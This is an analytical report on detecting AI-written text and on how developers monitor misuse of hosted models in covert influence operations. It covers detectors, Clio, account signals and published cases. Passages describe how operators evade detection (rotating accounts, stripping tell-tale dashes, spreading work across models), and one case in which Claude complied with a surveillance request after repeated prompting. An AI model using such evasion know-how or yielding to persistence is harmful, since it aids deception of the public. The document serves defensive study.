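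The readers looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic sentences, vague optimistic endings and quotations in which every expert sounds the same. One reader noticed that the same names kept appearing, with an Emily or a Sarah in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

Voting mattered because individual readers were much less reliable than the group. One reader caught all of Claude's articles but only 5 of o1-pro's 30, because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the round with Claude. The five readers paid attention to different clues, so they seldom all made the same mistake.

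Five people are too few to show that frequent users in general have this skill. The group did not flag any of the 150 human-written articles, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. At a base rate of 1%, a panel could therefore produce more false alarms than correct flags. Each reader also received $2 per article, so having five people read all 10,000 articles in the earlier example would cost $100,000. It would be more practical to have software pick out suspicious articles and experienced readers check them.

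Software can also help readers spot generated text. GLTR, a tool from 2019, colours each word according to its rank in a language model's list of candidates, so that a long run of predictable words stands out. In an experiment by its developers, untrained readers detected 54% of generated texts without the tool and 72% with it. Newer models may leave less obvious patterns, but an experienced reader can still explain the verdict, which most detectors cannot do. A newspaper or a court can check a specific reason, such as the claim that every quotation in an article has the same rhythm, but cannot check a bare score of 0.97.

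### Ordinary people use models too

Even a correct flag shows only that a model had some part in a text, which is now true of a good deal of ordinary writing. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It labelled 5.2% as generated and 3.9% as mixed, or about 9% combined. The combined share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. By topic, it was highest for weather reports, at about 28%, and was 4.3% for articles about conflict and war.

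The result depends on the detector, Pangram, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. A check on older articles is somewhat reassuring, since Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles that the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal had published before December 2022. At that rate of 0.1%, about 170 of the 17,059 flags in the main survey would be false alarms. But local newspapers may use more formulaic language than national opinion pages and so trigger more errors. GPTZero, another detector, agreed with Pangram on only 78% of a sample of the articles that Pangram had labelled as generated.

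Prominent people use models for political writing as well. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged about 4.6% of the opinion articles in the three national papers, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces were by guest contributors, including senators, governors and Nobel laureates, so the use of AI to write a political argument is not evidence of a covert operation.

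Undisclosed use of AI is also weak evidence of disinformation. Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles from different newspapers and found that 96.5% of the authors had not disclosed using AI. False statements are weak evidence too, because language models invent facts and editors fail to notice, so an article can mislead readers without being disinformation. At least one invented claim appeared in 41 of 100 articles that Pangram had labelled as generated, compared with 5 of 100 that it had labelled as human.

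Generated text is even more common on the wider web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detectors' errors. They sampled about 5.1 million pages, dating from 2019 to 2026, from the public archive Common Crawl. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, which include many small businesses and personal pages, and 11.6% on the most central ones. The overall share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025.

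Watermarks will identify many more harmless texts, because they can mark writing that a model only corrected. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release a person drafted could carry the mark after Claude cleaned it up or translated it. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) says that the AI Act does not require a mark on text that a model only proofread, but that Claude's watermark marks it anyway.

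As generated text becomes more common, a detector's flag is more likely to be correct but is weaker evidence of the writer's intentions. Suppose a covert campaign produced 10 out of 10,000 news articles, all with a model, and ordinary journalists used AI in 9% of the rest. A detector that made no mistakes would flag 909 articles, 899 of them by ordinary journalists.

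## Monitoring a released model for misuse

When a detector flags a text, that is weak evidence of what the writer intended, so developers also monitor the people who use their models. OpenAI could monitor only public discussion of GPT-2, but a company that hosts its model can also examine prompts, outputs and account records.

### Forum talk about GPT-2

In OpenAI's full report on the release, Solaiman and colleagues sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers by skill and resources:

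1. Low-skilled people with few resources, driven by ideology or curiosity. An example is the trolls who fed offensive phrases to Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay until it repeated them.
2. People with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product, such as a spam tool or a generator of fake news articles.
3. Advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-backed ones.

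OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. People in the lower two tiers often coordinate and share tools in such places, so outsiders can watch them prepare. State agencies have their own staff and little reason to ask strangers for help. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to fighting these agencies, and considered governments and specialist security companies better equipped to track them.

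OpenAI found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct misuse. These discussions had declined by the May 2019 release, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. OpenAI thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted most of the discussion. By November, it had still found no clear cases of people sharing malicious code, and only a few explicit public plans to misuse the model. Some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no sign that they had started writing code for it.

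This is reasonable evidence about the lower two tiers, although people who stop talking in public may have moved to a private channel. It provides almost no evidence about the third tier, because the forums would look the same whether or not a state was using the model. OpenAI did know that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

Sorting people by skill has also become less useful. Solaiman and colleagues warned that an easy-to-use service for generating text could let unskilled people use it maliciously. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic concluded from hacking cases that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it.

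### From a suspicious prompt to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, divides the work on a hosted model into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

Detection relies heavily on classifiers, programs that automatically flag conversations that may break the rules. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines these with user reports. User reports probably help little against propaganda, since the only user in the conversation is the propagandist. Tips from outside are more useful. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, two came to light through tips, one from the research project All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI. Anthropic's own systems had apparently missed both. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our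 models* (2026) describes an investigation that the company began after a lead from Meta.

Investigators then look for signs that several accounts belong together or that their users are hiding something. Each sign also has ordinary explanations.

| Signal | Why it raises suspicion | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in one language, posts in another | Someone is writing for a foreign audience | Translation, migration, export business |
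| VPN or foreign phone number | The user is hiding a location | Privacy, travel |
| Activity only in one country's office hours | Paid staff may be doing the work there | Any office job |
| Same prompt template on many accounts | One operator may control them all | A template shared online |
| Registration email known from an earlier attack | The account may belong to a known group | A stolen address |
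| Output posted word for word under several names | The names may be fake | Ghostwriting |

Small details of how accounts are used can be evidence of misuse. OpenAI investigated users who wrote emails on behalf of a supposed Hong Kong consultancy but prompted in simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of mainland China. They were also active mostly in mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. An OpenAI report from October 2025 describes a hacking case in which many accounts were active in the same narrow time windows and each worked on a single kind of task, as if a team had divided up the work.

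Some signs of misuse are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose that 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an influence operation, and that 80% of those accounts use a VPN, compared with 20% of ordinary ones. Finding a VPN then multiplies the odds by four, to about 1 in 25,000. If writing political posts in a foreign language is 50 times as common among operators, an account with both signs has about a 1 in 500 chance of belonging to an operation. Sharing a template with a group of other accounts might be 3,000 times as common among operators, and an account that also did this would have odds of about 6 to 1 of belonging to an operation.

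These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the signals are unrelated among ordinary users, but for some people they are closely related. An exiled dissident, for example, may well use a VPN and write about politics in two languages, and so resemble a government propagandist.

Attribution, or working out who is behind an operation, often depends on the operators' carelessness. Iranian users accessed Claude through VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation. Account records may still identify only the people doing the work. Anthropic traced one network of fake news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm which customers had paid for it.

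The developer disrupts an operation by banning its accounts, but operators can often get around a ban. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Others move to a different company's model. OpenAI found that an operation Anthropic had exposed in 2025 was run by an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

The company also decides what counts as misuse. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WDBO, Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun calls this an uncomfortable position because the companies are making value judgments for all of society without democratic oversight.

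After a ban, Anthropic uses what it has learned to improve its classifiers, policies and other safeguards. Detection improved this way should work best against operators who return with the same habits. The safeguards remain uneven. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting, and in another it complied across many sessions.

The last step is to share web domains, account names and other indicators with platforms, governments and the public. Publishing the signs of AI use can also show operators what to hide. After months of online discussion about long dashes as a sign of AI writing, OpenAI found a scam network removing them. An article from a Russian-run account appeared on a Ghanaian news site with its dashes removed, which garbled the text.

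### Privacy and the Clio system

A host cannot have staff read every conversation, because there are millions of messages a day and people tell chatbots private things. Anthropic instead uses a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task the user asked for. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts browse the groups rather than the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

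The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, since people use slang, sarcasm and references that a summary can miss.

Clio protects privacy in four ways:

- The model leaves private details out of each conversation summary.
- The system drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
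- The model leaves private details out of the group descriptions as well.
- A final automated check removes any group whose description still contains such details.

In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no group with private information got through. The audit tested the system's performance but did not provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to rich written descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker could extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

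When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off two of the four protections, the minimum group size and the final check. It can also link the results to individual accounts so that it can ban them. Only a few authorised staff may see these results, and designated reviewers can read the conversations behind a suspicious group. Privacy in these searches therefore depends much more on limiting who has access than on what the software removes.

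Clio can reveal abuse that no single conversation shows. Anthropic found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual request broke the rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, rewording each prompt does not necessarily hide the connection. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on Clio groups alone, since the groups could include innocent users.

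Clio can also reveal mistakes in the ordinary classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning conversations were, then compared each group's average rating with how often the classifiers flagged it. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where they differed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and questions about Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A similar weakness with translated propaganda would matter a lot, because operators often use models for translation.

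### How early a developer can see an operation

A social media company usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating. Anthropic says it may see one "while the operation is still being built", because people use Claude to plan campaigns, choose targets and write material.

Monitoring offers a real advantage, but Anthropic's published cases do not show the company stopping an influence operation before launch. All nine operations in its September 2026 report already had material online or on air. In one, a former editor at a Russian state outlet had used Claude while spreading false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. The report covers operations Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the ban came at least two months after the vote. In several other cases, Anthropic says it acted before the operation had built an audience.

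The published cases may understate how often early detection works, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel ones, and there is little to report about a campaign that was stopped before it published anything.

Discovering a planned operation early is of limited use if the developer only refuses to help. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Because the account was still open, OpenAI could learn what had happened and look for the posts. Developers lose this chance if they ban a user at the first suspicious request, but they risk helping the operation if they wait.

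### What a host misses

That user's reports also referred to DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models that the operation ran on its own equipment. OpenAI learned this only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports, and would not have seen them if the user had edited them with a local model too.

Other operators divide their work among several hosted models. The operator in Bangladesh had Claude write at least 1,500 image prompts. Claude could not generate images, so other companies' models probably made the pictures. OpenAI found a Russian-linked user asking ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini. Companies can connect the parts of such an operation if they share what they find, but each first has to recognise the activity on its own model as suspicious.

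Misuse is hard to detect when the requests look innocent one by one. OpenAI calls this the "gray zone", and its examples include translating texts, modifying code and creating a website. It therefore looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging single exchanges. Even a pattern can be ambiguous. A Kenyan marketer used the same template to produce batches of political tweets and advertisements for shops, so a monitor could not tell propaganda from ordinary commercial work by the workflow alone.

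Investigators also can't always tell from an account who is using it. Anthropic has found people reselling access to Claude, so that many customers share a few accounts. In a hacking case, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks, and the activity would have appeared under the victim's name during that time. Clio's searches don't cover some accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose agreements with Anthropic rule out retaining their data.

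Some misuse will leave no pattern, and nobody will report it. For example, a propagandist who uses one account to request one well-written article a week could easily look like any other writer. Clio groups many similar conversations, so it is poorly suited to finding a single serious case. Tamkin and colleagues accept that it cannot prove a kind of misuse is absent.

### What platforms and outside researchers see

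Social media companies can see a suspicious account's posts no matter which model or person wrote them, so they can find campaigns that use open-weight models. They also have records of how accounts behave over time. For example, Facebook's public information showed that a page called "Kenya Watchtower" had previously been called "Farmtown5", which OpenAI took as a sign that the operators had acquired it from an unrelated supplier. For other pages posing as African news outlets, Facebook listed administrators in Russia and Ukraine.

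Platforms also know how many people viewed a post, whereas a developer can't see what happens to text after it leaves its service. To trace the text, the developer has to search the public internet for matches. OpenAI matched comments generated by ChatGPT to posts by a range of accounts on X and Telegram, but could not establish how the comments had got there.

Outside researchers can investigate the people and organisations involved. All Eyes on Wagner reported that the Wagner Group had created and funded a radio station in the Central African Republic, where someone was using Claude to produce pro-Russian material. Public records can expose invented experts. OpenAI's investigators searched Norwegian research databases for an author who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, and found no record of him.

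Platforms and outside researchers normally don't have the prompts, which can be unusually direct evidence of intent. The Kenyan marketer's tweets might have passed for spontaneous opinions, but in the prompts, the marketer explicitly told Claude to make them look that way.

### What the published numbers count

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. The first figure below comes from its *Platform Security* (2025), and the others come from the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

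| Period | Accounts banned |
|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million |

The latest figure is nearly eight times the previous one, but that doesn't show that misuse grew eightfold. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the reasons for a ban include repeated violations of the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported country, and breaking the terms of service. A crackdown on accounts from unsupported countries could raise the total by millions even if none of those accounts were used for propaganda.

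AI companies may ban users for political activity that isn't disinformation. Anthropic prohibits using Claude for political campaigning, and most of the election-related activity it removed before the 2024 US election involved general campaign tasks, such as writing campaign material.

Some bans are also mistakes. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of appeals. In late 2024 the figure was about 4%. Anthropic may have become more willing to reverse bans, or it may be banning more people wrongly. At an average of 63,000 bans a day, staff can hardly review each one before it takes effect.

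Counts of exposed operations are more relevant, but much smaller. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks, including hackers and scammers as well as propagandists. It described seven more cases in February 2026, two in June in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, one in August and two in October, for a total of more than 50.

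These cases are not units of equal size. A single Claude account supplied about 70 fake news sites that published at least 8,913 articles, while some of OpenAI's cases involved large clusters of accounts. The count also depends on how hard the company looks and what it chooses to publish:

disclosed operations = operations using the model × share detected × share disclosed

The number of operations a developer reports can rise while the actual number falls, if its monitoring improves. Suppose that 400 operations use a model in one year, and the developer detects and discloses 10% of them, or 40. The next year only 300 operations use the model, but the developer's improved monitoring detects 20% of them, so it reports 60.

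A developer could estimate how common misuse is by investigating a random sample of accounts instead of only the suspicious ones. But influence operations are probably rare. If 1 account in 100,000 belonged to one, a sample of a million accounts would contain only about ten, and investigators would miss any that looked ordinary.

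## What counts as evidence of malicious use

Any count of exposed operations depends on what the developer accepts as evidence. When OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in November 2019, it had found discussion of misuse but no code, documentation or actual misuse. Later investigators also try to prove that the text served a deceptive campaign and to identify who ran it.

### A scale of evidence

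Put in order, these criteria make a scale with five steps.

| Evidence | What it proves | Innocent explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| People discuss misuse | Someone is interested | Curiosity, boasting, worry after a news story |
| Someone writes code or instructions | Someone has put work into it | Research, a detection project, an ordinary marketing tool |
| Someone has the model write deceptive text | The model can do the job, and someone asked it to | A test, satire, a draft that nobody published |
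| The text appears in a deceptive campaign | The campaign used the model's work | The user wrote for a client and did not know about the false names |
| Investigators identify the actor | A particular person or organisation did the work | An employee acting alone, or a contractor whose client knew nothing |

Code and generated text are weaker evidence of malicious use than they seem. Kreps and McCain had GPT-2 write 900 false stories about North Korea for a survey on credibility, and a log of their requests would have looked much like a propagandist's.

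It can also be unclear whether generated text was ever used. Users posing as a Hong Kong consultancy asked for emails to American officials and analysts that would flatter the recipient and quickly move the conversation to a video call. OpenAI considered this a possible recruitment attempt by a foreign intelligence service, but could not determine whether the users had sent any of the emails.

Finding the model's exact words online removes much of this doubt. In another case from the same February 2026 report, a user connected to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account, which would not happen if six unrelated people had written their tweets independently.

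The scale leaves out falsehood because an influence operation can spread true statements under false names. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) explains that the company acts against covert networks because of their deceptive behaviour and coordination, regardless of what they post. The scale also leaves out the use of AI because, although Meta describes AI-generated content as a near-standard part of many of the threats it tracks, such content is common in honest writing too.

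### What silence showed about GPT-2

OpenAI's evidence in 2019 reached only the lowest step of this scale, so its finding of no *strong* evidence of misuse was accurate. That finding was reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI would have noticed misuse.

If there was a 30% chance, before anyone looked, that someone was misusing GPT-2, we would expect people to misuse 300 of 1,000 models released in the same situation. This example assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm.

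- Monitoring that catches 80% of misuse finds 240 cases. It finds nothing on the other 760 models, and people are misusing 60 of those, or about 8%.
- Monitoring that catches 10% of misuse finds 30 cases. It finds nothing on the other 970 models, and people are misusing 270 of those, or about 28%.

The general formula, with *p* for the chance of misuse before looking and *c* for the share of misuse that monitoring catches, is

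chance of misuse after silence = p × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − p × c)

Good monitoring that finds nothing cuts the estimated risk by almost three quarters. Poor monitoring that finds nothing leaves it nearly where it was.

OpenAI's forum monitoring might have caught 80% of misuse by trolls and amateur programmers, but probably at most 10% of misuse by state agencies. Suppose there was a 30% chance that trolls and amateurs were misusing GPT-2 and, independently, a 30% chance that state agencies were. After OpenAI finds nothing, the chance that at least one of the two groups was misusing it falls from 51% to about 34%. Most of the remaining risk comes from state agencies.

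Watching for longer helps only if each month brings a new chance of catching someone. If that chance is an independent 10% each month, ten months without catching anyone would lower the estimated risk from 30% to about 13%. But an agency that never discusses its work on forums will be no easier to detect in the tenth month than in the first, so the estimate for it should stay near 28%.

The timing of the finding also limits what it covers. OpenAI published it on the day it released the full model, so outsiders could not yet have misused that version unless they had built their own copy. The 774-million-parameter version had been public for less than three months.

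OpenAI later consulted professional threat analysts to get better evidence of misuse by states. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that the analysts had seen no discernible change since GPT-2's release in the operations that might benefit from language models. Analysts study the campaigns themselves, so this is stronger evidence than an absence of signs on forums. It is still limited, because a campaign that replaces some of its writers with a model may look the same from outside.

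The analysts also gave a reason to expect little misuse. Nobody had convincingly shown that language models wrote better propaganda than existing methods, and controlling what the models wrote was still difficult. This argument lowers the starting estimate of misuse, which matters more than finding no misuse when monitoring is poor. If the chance of misuse by a state was 10% to begin with, and monitoring that catches a tenth of cases finds nothing, the chance is still about 9%.

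### Chinese accounts writing as Americans

OpenAI's June 2026 report has much stronger evidence. It describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to people in China. Users in one group, called "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote prompts in simplified Chinese and asked for English comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. The comments blamed data centres for rising electricity costs. They also asked for comic strips about a grid operator's auction prices, based on a regional newspaper's reporting. OpenAI found the comments and images on X, where apparently fake accounts had posted them next to links to real news stories.

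The users invented several identities and had ChatGPT polish work reports about them. The reports covered how to build trustworthy personas with believable daily lives, keep backup accounts and prevent Facebook from noticing that the accounts were working together. The users also uploaded a document on their strategy for influencing public opinion. These are stronger evidence of malicious use than asking in Chinese for an English comment about an electricity bill, which an immigrant in Ohio might also do.

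There is less evidence about who was responsible. OpenAI believes it was probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments, but the report includes little of the evidence for this.

In the other group, "Tech and Tariffs", users asked for short comments and cartoons about American tariffs and technology policy. They wanted the cartoons to show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user described the accounts they ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform, and asked for content that would benefit China. That request has no obvious innocent explanation. The group's vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the users worked for.

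OpenAI also connects this group to a set of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed their data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI infers the connection from their behavior, not from logs. They repeatedly amplified the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and once, accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts quoting that post were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. This makes a shared operator likely, but two networks that promote the same causes could also find and repost each other.

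OpenAI is more cautious about a third connection. One X account had shared images that also appeared in an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI says this is not enough to prove that the two operations were connected.

OpenAI has a stake in this argument because it needs data centres and one of the networks attacked it by name. The report does not show that opposition to data centres comes from China, though a reader could easily take it that way. According to the report, the operators exploited concerns Americans already had, and most of the posts it covers drew little or no visible engagement.

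### A campaign the model refused to plan

The case that OpenAI calls China's "cyber special operations" has good evidence of a campaign and of who was behind it, but the model did little of the work. It includes the plan against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, that ChatGPT refused to develop in October 2025 for a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The plan had six elements:

1. posting and amplifying negative comments about her
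2. attacking her stance on immigration, partly through complaints from fake foreign residents
3. stirring up anger over the cost of living
4. accusing her of far-right leanings
5. directing anger at American tariffs
6. spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia, where she had criticised human rights conditions

The status report the user brought to ChatGPT later that month covered the first five elements. It claimed the operation had launched several hashtags, including one that means "right-wing symbiont".

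OpenAI then searched for that hashtag and found a small number of posts using it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, starting in late October. The hashtag appeared with memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and about the harm that American tariffs did to Japanese farmers. In November, similar accounts switched to a more idiomatic Japanese version of the phrase.

An unusual hashtag is better evidence than a common complaint, because many people criticise Takaichi but few would invent this hashtag. The user might still have seen the posts online and claimed credit for them, but this is less likely because the user's October plan had combined far-right accusations with American tariffs about two weeks before the memes appeared. None of the online material that OpenAI found appeared to come from its models.

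The evidence for the campaign reaches the top of the scale, but ChatGPT's documented contribution was editing reports. The user's reports mentioned other models, but OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had used them. A list of "influence operations that used AI" would include this case alongside ones in which a model wrote every post.

The reports made much larger claims too. They described 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere and more than 100 tactics. OpenAI could check some of this against public traces:

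- The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photos for the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported a wave of such material from August 2023, and OpenAI found an X account from that time posing as his funeral committee.
- The user described impersonating the dissident Hui Bo. OpenAI found many copies of his X profile, and five Bluesky accounts in his name, all created on the same day.
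- The user claimed that false reports had led X to restrict Hui's account. It was indeed restricted, but OpenAI could not confirm that the reports were the cause.

Staff who report to superiors have a reason to exaggerate, so an unflattering figure deserves more trust than a flattering one. In one update, the user wrote that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms and that fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. The user is unlikely to have invented such a poor result for a superior.

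### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations.

| Target | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | What they used Claude for |
|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | A Russian speaker working for Politology, an influence branch of the Wagner Group | Radio content, staff contracts, scoring employees |
| Audiences on six continents | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites |
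| Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul | Software to target voters and run about 1,000 fake X accounts |
| Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's viewers | Four people supplying Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts |
| Iran and foreign countries | People at three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and personas |
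| Rural Bangladesh | One person in Gaibandha District | Invented news stories |
| Iranians at home and abroad | People connected to the exiled opposition group MEK | Impersonating an activist, profiling people inside Iran |
| Kenya | One marketer, sponsor unknown | Tweets in batches of 50 |
| The Muslim Brotherhood and UN investigators | One operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Testimony for others to read at the UN, files on critics |

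Anthropic connects seven of the nine cases to an organisation or government, with varying confidence. It has high confidence in the link to Emirati officials. In the MEK case, at least four of the people worked for the group's official media, and they shared an AI agent whose memory files held common instructions. Anthropic thinks the operation was probably directed centrally but could not verify how much control the leadership had.

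Some of the best evidence of intent comes from exchanges in which Claude objected. One user who supplied content to Russian state media produced claims that Claude marked as unverified, then told Claude to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. After that, it would be hard for the user to argue that they had believed the claims were well supported. In the Central African case, the user had Claude score employees' articles partly on their politics. When Claude pointed this out, the user renamed the criterion in neutral terms and kept using it.

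The Bangladeshi case shows how evidence can accumulate. One person ran a program called "fake_news_3.py", which asked Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts in Bengali. The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule. The operator saved the texts in cloud folders, along with the material for turning them into audio and video. A second program scheduled the videos on YouTube well in advance.

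The program's name proves little, since a researcher building a fake news detector might choose the same one. The operator's notes are much stronger evidence. They include a request for simple stories "so even village people understand" and the remark that "no one knows the news is fake". The operator also rotated through 29 accounts, which a researcher would have no obvious need to do, and had a program for publishing the stories.

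Anthropic found videos matching the operation's output on several channels, but it could not identify the channels that had published all of it. It also found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work. The evidence therefore shows that there was a deceptive campaign and roughly where the person who ran it was, but not whether anyone else was behind it.

Anthropic says the output was at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts. These are exactly the totals for 100 batches, so they were probably calculated from a count or estimate of batches and should not be treated as three separate measurements.

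### What outsiders can check

Developers choose which cases to publish, and a case with a named culprit makes a better report. Investigators may therefore identify the organisation behind an operation less often than the seven attributions in nine cases suggest. Meta makes a related point about its data on people who ask its AI for hacking help: "what we observe is shaped by where and how we look".

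Outsiders can check only part of the evidence in such a report. In the French case, anyone can look up the fake news sites, see that they share hosting, and compare the almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda that appeared on them within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. But only Anthropic has the prompts, so readers have to trust that the company quotes them fairly and has not left out any that count against its conclusions. Publishing the full logs would expose the users' private data and help other operators avoid detection, but developers could at least state, for each conclusion, whether it rests on logs, public traces or both.

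The summaries in these reports can also overstate the evidence in the cases. Anthropic's list of trends mentions ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". According to the case description, the testimony was written for two people to deliver, and Anthropic cannot confirm whether any of it reached its intended audience.

Logs include operators' claims about their own work, which may be untrue. The Turkish company advertised its Malaysian platform as "military-grade", and its dashboard credited one official's account with figures in the millions. Anthropic could not verify these figures, and the software let users set how many artificial views a target should receive. The Rybar user had ChatGPT edit proposals for interference campaigns in Africa with budgets of up to $600,000 a year, but OpenAI found no matching activity on the ground. A proposal shows that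 someone wanted to sell a campaign, and perhaps that a buyer was interested, but not that the campaign took place.

### The Burke Institute dispute

OpenAI reported in August 2026 that people in Russia had used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts in Israel, and had told the model to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. One of them also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Western countries and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of the channels' activity. Some of the channels shared the institute's posts. The case is a useful test because the institute publicly disputes the accusation and journalists have checked parts of it.

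OpenAI concluded that the institute appeared to be the core of the operation. Besides the copied articles, its website had a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia, and one text called Germany's former governing parties the "Svetofor coalition". Germans call them the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. The phrase is good evidence that the text was translated from a Slavic language. Because many people in Israel speak Russian, it is only weak evidence that the operation was Russian.

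The institute rejected the accusation in a statement about Le Monde's coverage. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes its main argument, that third parties' use of its name or publications "does not, in itself, constitute evidence of cooperation, coordination, funding". This is a fair point, because anyone can promote a website they don't run, and ChatGPT logs can show that people in Russia promoted the institute.

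To explain the copied articles, the institute told The Jerusalem Post that it publishes original research and also maintains an open library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". But some of the attributions were wrong. The site credited an article by three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute to Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist, and used her photograph.

OpenAI suspected that the institute was hiding where its material came from. This error could also be a careless mix-up, because one of the real authors is Kate Hooper. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the site changed the name to Hooper's after OpenAI's report, which fits either explanation.

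The list of experts is harder to excuse. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor listed on the site as an expert, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with the institute. Other listed experts had died before it was founded. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt found at least three current and former experts from her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, who had never heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being its partner. The institute's statement, which carried no person's name, did not address that denial.

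Outside reporting therefore confirmed that the institute misrepresented its connections, but not that Russians ran it. Someone else could have set up the fake think tank to sell prestige or collect donations, and Russian propagandists could then have promoted it because they liked its index.

Meta's involvement makes this less likely. According to Brandt, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram, and reported that the operators had tried to place invented research papers by fictitious authors on real academic websites. That suggests the people promoting the institute were also creating academic material, as the institute did. Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, notes that OpenAI and Meta both consider the institute part of a Russian operation. Their conclusions are not fully independent, because Meta acted after reviewing information from OpenAI, but Meta could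 check that information against its own account records.

Some coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that OpenAI had found 34 of 36 articles misattributed to other authors, but OpenAI had found that 34 were copied and only some of those were misattributed. The introduction to Brandt's article says the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute, including its papers and index, but OpenAI had said its models did not write the papers or the index's country reports.

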